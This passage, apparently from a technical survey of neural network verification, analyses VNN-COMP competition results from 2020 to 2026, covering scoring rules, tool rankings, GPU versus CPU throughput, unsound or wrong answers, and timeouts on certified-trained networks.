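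They needed accurate LPs because their problems require the minimum itself. Accurate LPs would help a neural network verifier less. With fixed intermediate bounds, β-CROWN already approaches the LP bound from below, and the clipping example shows that even an exact LP can fail when its triangle relaxation is outdated. Solving an LP at every node would be most useful where the final bound is still far from its optimum after the usual gradient steps.

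*Fit-LRP* comes closest within verification to bringing back nodes bounded by solving a linear program (LP). It computes exact final bounds with an LP solver on a CPU, and these bounds greatly reduce the number of subproblems. According to the paper, the remaining obstacle is that a GPU computes the intermediate bounds in parallel, while the final bounds have to wait for the CPU's LP solver.

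## VNN-COMP, 2020–2026: what the rankings show about throughput

Most of the comparisons so far come from researchers testing their own verifiers, often against published figures from other machines. VNN-COMP is closer to a neutral test because the organisers now run every tool. In 2020 each team ran its own tool on its own CPUs, and nobody ranked the results. The organisers introduced common hardware and file formats in 2021, and α,β-CROWN has won every year since. The runners-up were VeriNet in 2021, MN-BaB in 2022 and the CPU verifier Marabou in 2023.

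Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best-performing tools are branch-and-bound verifiers that use linear bound propagation on GPUs. The detailed results suggest that throughput decides the ranking on some benchmarks, mainly image classifiers, but a large part of the overall ranking has other causes.

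### Machines, time limits and points

Each team chooses one of three Amazon cloud machines that cost about the same to rent:

| Virtual CPUs | Main memory | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 256 GB | none |
| 32 | 128 GB | NVIDIA A10G, 24 GB |
| 8 | 61 GB | NVIDIA V100, 16 GB |

From 2024 to 2026, every team chose one of the first two hardware options. A team that chooses the A10G gives up half of the virtual CPUs but keeps 32, so a "GPU tool" can still run Gurobi on them. Several GPU tools do, including the winner on some benchmarks.

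Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each property, and the rules cap the total at six hours per benchmark. The limit is 116 seconds for an aircraft collision-avoidance (ACAS Xu) property, 100 seconds for a CIFAR-100 image and 20 seconds for a property in safeNLP, a set of small sentence classifiers.

A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers then divide each tool's points on a benchmark by the best tool's points and multiply by 100, counting a negative total as zero. Every benchmark is worth up to 100 points, whether it has 12 properties or 1,080, so one property can be worth 8.3 points on the smallest benchmark and less than 0.1 on the largest.

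VNN-COMP gave a bonus for fast answers until the organisers dropped it in 2024, as Brix, Bak and colleagues explain in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). Since then, speed has affected the score only by determining whether a tool answers before the time limit. On one ACAS Xu property in 2026, α,β-CROWN took 2.3 seconds and the CPU tool nnenum took 61.5 seconds, and both earned 10 points.

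### The leading tools since 2024

The table gives each tool's score in the main track, which contains the benchmarks that at least half the teams voted for. The 2025 scores come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

| Tool | Bounding method | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bound propagation, with split constraints and cuts | 1,200.0 (GPU) | 1,566.9 (GPU) | 2,344.0 (GPU) |
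| Vibecheck | Bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer solving | – | – | 2,278.6 (GPU) |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes | 1,000.8 (CPU) | 1,228.4 (CPU) | 1,813.6 (GPU) |
| NeuralSAT | Approximate bounds inside a SAT-style search | 1,113.1 (GPU) | 1,430.2 (GPU) | 1,725.5 (GPU) |
| NNV | Star sets | 530.0 (CPU) | 796.4 (GPU) | 1,149.5 (GPU) |
| CORA | Zonotopes, in batches | 439.5 (GPU) | 987.2 (GPU) | 1,055.5 (GPU) |
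| Marabou | Convex optimisation, with faster approximate bounds | 751.0 (CPU) | – | – |
| nnenum | Star sets | 572.5 (CPU) | 740.3 (CPU) | 489.3 (CPU) |
| *Highest possible* | | 1,200 | 1,600 | 2,400 |

A zonotope describes a set of values as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared variables, each between −1 and 1. Bounding an output requires adding up absolute values, which is fast on a GPU. A star set also places linear constraints on the shared variables, so it can describe the network's possible outputs more exactly. However, computing an exact bound then requires solving a linear program (LP), which nnenum does on the CPU.

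The 2024 scores for NeuralSAT and CORA are corrected. Both tools wrote counterexamples in a format slightly different from the one the scoring program required, so it counted correct answers as wrong. NeuralSAT officially came last with 0 points, and tools on the CPU-only machine took second through fifth place. After the correction, NeuralSAT was second and the four CPU tools moved down to third through sixth. A CPU tool still reached 83% of the winner's score.

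That tool was PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List. It ran on the CPU-only machine in 2024 and 2025 and on the A10G in 2026. Its score was 83% of the winner's in 2024, 78% in 2025 and 77% in 2026, so it came no closer to the top after moving to a GPU. The GPU may still have helped, because the number of benchmarks doubled over the same period.

### The 2026 results

Thirteen tools took part in 2026, and ten of them ran on the A10G machine. They took first place, last place and most of the places in between. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 properties. These are the results for eight of the tools:

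| Place | Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers | Benchmarks entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 24 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | 24 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 24 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 22 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 | 19 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 | 11 |
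| 9 | SuperSimple (CPU) | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | 17 |
| 11 | nnenum (CPU) | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 | 13 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the properties and had the best score, alone or tied, on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. Its developers proposed seven of the benchmarks themselves, which might look like an unfair advantage. However, the three on which it did not come first are all among those seven, so it had the top score on every benchmark that came from someone else.

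Vibecheck came within 3% of the winner in its first year. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that developers describe what they want and leave most of the programming to the model. They describe its central component, a GPU branch-and-bound solver, as "maybe new". Vibecheck also includes zonotopes, star sets, a mixed-integer solver and bound propagation with optimised slopes.

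Vibecheck gave no answers that were scored as wrong, while α,β-CROWN gave one. The organisers can catch a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample, so this is good evidence that Vibecheck is sound but not a guarantee. The evidence is strongest on SoundnessBench, whose proposers built in counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. Vibecheck solved 53 of the benchmark's 60 properties. α,β-CROWN solved 59, but the penalty for its one wrong answer put its score below Vibecheck's.

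Wehbe and Bak entered both Vibecheck, which scored 2,278.6 on a GPU, and nnenum, which scored 489.3 on CPUs. The difference is weak evidence about the hardware, because Vibecheck also uses different algorithms and can read many more kinds of network.

### Counterexamples without a search

A tool can solve a property by finding a counterexample, without bounding any subproblems, so most tools begin with an attack such as projected gradient descent. This attack starts from an input in the box and repeatedly moves it in the direction that lowers $f$ fastest, while keeping it inside the box.

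Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, wrote SuperSimple as a baseline. It runs a gradient attack, then CROWN, then CROWN with optimised slopes, and stops if none of them settles the property. It never splits the problem into subproblems, and it ran on the CPU-only machine. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN both use auto_LiRPA to compute bounds, so comparing them is fairly close to comparing α,β-CROWN with and without its search.

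On the 16 benchmarks where SuperSimple solved at least one property, it found 1,007 counterexamples to α,β-CROWN's 1,087, but proved only 544 properties to α,β-CROWN's 1,607. Faster bounding and better search therefore matter mostly for proofs. Counterexamples made up more than a third of everything α,β-CROWN solved.

Proofs also need little search on some benchmarks. On a set of malware classifiers, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 properties, one fewer than α,β-CROWN and one more than Vibecheck. It proved nothing on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet. To make these two benchmarks harder, their proposers had removed the images that plain CROWN can verify. Search therefore has more weight in the competition than it would on a random sample of images, which would include easy ones.

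Differences in attacks can also affect the rankings. The traffic-sign benchmark uses networks whose weights or activations can only be −1 or 1. No tool proved any of its 45 properties. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one. Vibecheck scored 38.9 points less than α,β-CROWN on this benchmark, which is more than half of the 65.4 points that separated it from first place overall.

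### How many kinds of network a tool can read

A tool gets no points for a benchmark whose networks it cannot load. The clearest example is Bright, from the University of Kent, which implements GPU bound propagation in the style of β-CROWN and supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. It entered 11 benchmarks and scored 1,000.5 in total. PyRAT scored about 995 on the same 11 but finished four places higher because it also scored on the other 13 benchmarks.

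Bright is also useful because it has the basic GPU recipe with few of the later additions. On its 11 benchmarks, it reached 91% of α,β-CROWN's score. It matched α,β-CROWN on three but fell well behind on the harder image networks and on a benchmark whose networks contain artificially destabilised neurons.

For nnenum the effect is larger. It finished 1,855 points behind the winner:

- 1,144 of those points come from the 12 benchmarks where nnenum solved nothing. It did not enter most of them.
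- 128 come from wrong answers on the other 12.
- The remaining 583 come from properties that nnenum left unsolved on networks it could evidently handle.

Only the last group, less than a third of the gap, is clearly related to the speed or tightness of nnenum's bounds. Some of the first group may be too, because a network that nnenum could not load looks the same in the results as one on which it always timed out.

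SuperSimple finished ahead of nnenum even though nnenum has a complete search and SuperSimple has none. SuperSimple can load more networks, and its attack is better at least on the image classifiers in the CORA benchmark, where it found 126 counterexamples and nnenum found one.

### Wrong answers and answers without proof

Each wrong answer loses 150 points, so a few can cancel a tool's entire score on a benchmark. On safeNLP, NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 properties and got 86 wrong. It earned 9,630 points and lost 12,900, so it scored zero. If wrong answers had earned nothing instead of losing points, NeuralSAT would have finished with about 1,866 points and taken third place from PyRAT.

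These errors were probably invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs. α,β-CROWN found 662 valid counterexamples on safeNLP. NeuralSAT's 573 valid ones and 86 errors add up to 659, which suggests that it found nearly all the violations but returned some counterexamples that failed the organisers' check. Agate, a new GPU tool, lost all its points because of invalid counterexamples. Its author, David Shriver, reports that a late bug corrupted them, and the scoring program counted 955 wrong answers.

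Checking counterexamples is hard because rounding can make the same input give slightly different outputs on different hardware. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues published two rankings, one with an exact check and one that accepted a counterexample if it missed the required output by at most a millionth. Under the looser check, the winner's score rose from 1,566.9 to 1,600, the maximum, and NeuralSAT's fell from 1,430.2 to 1,360.1. A looser check accepts more counterexamples, but each one can also cause another tool's correct proof to be marked wrong. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that misses by up to $10^{-4}$ earns its finder full points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise other tools.

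False proofs are harder to catch. SobolBox, a CPU tool, samples the network at many points, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and answers that the property holds if no output it finds violates it. Its developer, Sarthak Das, describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. In 2025, under the exact check, SobolBox got credit for 1,122 true properties, more than PyRAT's 1,074, and had 55 wrong answers. In 2026 it scored the full 100 on two benchmarks without proving any of the 79 properties it declared true.

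NNV's fifth place needs the same caution, although it looks like the best evidence in 2026 that a tool can do well without GPU throughput. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, ran on the GPU machine but works mainly with star sets on CPUs. It also includes a method based on conformal prediction, which estimates the range of outputs from samples and gives only a probabilistic guarantee. This method is the only part of NNV that uses the GPU, and it scales better to large networks than star sets do. In 2024, before NNV had it, the tool proved nothing on TinyImageNet. In 2026 it got credit for 80 proofs there and 93 on CIFAR-100, more than PyRAT on both. Ladner and colleagues do not list which method produced which answer, but many of these 173 proofs probably came from the conformal method.

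The vision-transformer results are open to a similar doubt. ACT, which finished tenth, reported proofs for all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN had 123, Vibecheck had 111, and no other tool had more than 70. Yet ACT solved only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 properties and 3% of those in the CORA benchmark. The vision-transformer benchmark's proposers had removed nearly every image with a known counterexample, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. In 2024 the α,β-CROWN team found that Marabou's competition version was unsound on the same benchmark. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the organizers had no good way to check them. Because scores are relative to the best tool, ACT's result lowered α,β-CROWN's score by 38.5 points, more than two thirds of all the points it missed.

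### Small networks on a CPU, image networks on a GPU

CPU tools have done best on networks with few inputs, or on properties that vary only a few inputs. On ACAS Xu, nnenum solved 185 of the 186 properties in 2024, one fewer than α,β-CROWN. In 2026 it proved the same 139 properties as the winner, but found three fewer counterexamples and gave one wrong answer. That year it also got full marks on an aircraft-maintenance benchmark and on an image-based taxiing controller with four inputs. Six other tools got full marks on the first and eight on the second, so these two benchmarks no longer distinguish between the stronger tools.

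CPU verifiers can also handle some large networks. VGGNet-16 has 138 million parameters, and in 2024 nnenum, which runs on a CPU, proved 13 of its 18 properties, three more than PyRAT. The properties allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. When only a few inputs can change, most of the network's neurons cannot switch between on and off. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, but the last four took about 17 minutes each.

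The picture changes on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, where every pixel can vary and the networks are residual networks with 17 to 19 convolutional layers. Each benchmark has 200 properties. The table gives the number each tool proved, without counterexamples:

| Tool | CIFAR-100, 2024 | CIFAR-100, 2026 | TinyImageNet, 2024 | TinyImageNet, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 117 | 127 | 131 | 139 |
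| Vibecheck | – | 125 | – | 139 |
| NeuralSAT | 89 | 104 | 95 | 100 |
| Bright | – | 89 | – | 104 |
| PyRAT | 67 (CPU) | 88 | 48 (CPU) | 75 |
| Marabou | 0 (CPU) | – | 0 (CPU) | – |
| SuperSimple | – | 0 (CPU) | – | 0 (CPU) |

PyRAT is the only tool in the table that changed machines. Between 2024 and 2026, its results rose by 31% on CIFAR-100 and 56% on TinyImageNet, while those of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which had the same GPU in both years, rose by between 5% and 17%. Some of PyRAT's gain may come from two years of software improvements. It is also slightly unclear whether its 2024 entry used a GPU, since the tool's description mentions GPU computation but the competition's table lists the CPU-only machine. Even so, this is the best evidence in the results that a GPU helps with image networks.

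The 2026 results are also evidence that performance depends on more than having a GPU. All the GPU tools in the table had the same card and time limit, yet α,β-CROWN proved 44% more CIFAR-100 properties than PyRAT.

### Tight methods and tuning in the top two

Much of the difference between GPU tools probably comes from what they do with each subproblem. The top two tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, both combine high throughput with slower, tighter methods. α,β-CROWN uses cutting planes, has included clipping since 2025, and switches to mixed-integer programming on some smaller networks. Vibecheck also includes a mixed-integer solver.

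The vision-transformer benchmark suggests how much the software matters. On the same type of machine, α,β-CROWN proved 84 of the benchmark's properties in 2024 and 123 in 2026, a rise of 46% that the hardware doesn't explain. The newer version may both run faster and compute tighter bounds, but the published results record only the answer and the time for each property, so they can't show how much each change contributed. A count of subproblems for each run, like those in the research papers, would be a much better test of throughput.

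Teams also differ in how much they tune their tools. They may choose different settings for each benchmark, as long as they do so before the organisers release the final properties. The α,β-CROWN team publishes its competition version separately from its main program and asks people to use the competition version only to reproduce the results. NNV's team also adapts its method to each benchmark. NeuralSAT uses the same settings for every benchmark, so its score is probably closer to what a new user would get. The organisers aim to reduce tuning in future competitions. Nobody has entered the same tool both tuned and untuned, so the effect of tuning on the ranking is unknown.

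The lsnc_relu benchmark may be the clearest evidence that raw search speed matters. It tests whether a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable, and its network has only six inputs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved all 68 true properties under time limits averaging about 27 seconds, and no other tool proved any. Tight bounds probably matter there too, given how much clipping shrank the search on the related lsnc benchmark.

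### Where the winner runs out of time

Neither throughput nor tight bounds are enough to solve a benchmark from 2026. Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with certified training, which adds bounds on the worst-case error to the training objective so that a verifier can later prove more about the network. Kaulen then ran α,β-CROWN in its standard configuration on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. In the table, $\epsilon$ is the largest allowed change to a pixel, and the last column is the share of images on which the verifier timed out.

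| Data and $\epsilon$ | Network | Correct without an attack | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

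In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 properties remained unsolved. At 1,000 seconds each, those runs alone took about 35 days of computing time.

So many properties time out that it is unclear which of the two CIFAR-10 networks trained for $\epsilon = 2/255$ is more robust. The standard network has higher proved robustness, at 66.04% compared with 60.28% for the wide network. But if every unsolved property were true, the wide network would be ahead, at 74.61% compared with 72.62%. Someone choosing between them on proved robustness might pick the one that is easier to verify instead of the one that is more robust.

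The competition used 60 of these properties, ten per network. For each network, Kaulen took two that α,β-CROWN had solved in under 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three on which it had timed out. Within time limits averaging six minutes, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples, as many as α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each found, but proved no properties. α,β-CROWN proved 27 of the other 49 properties.
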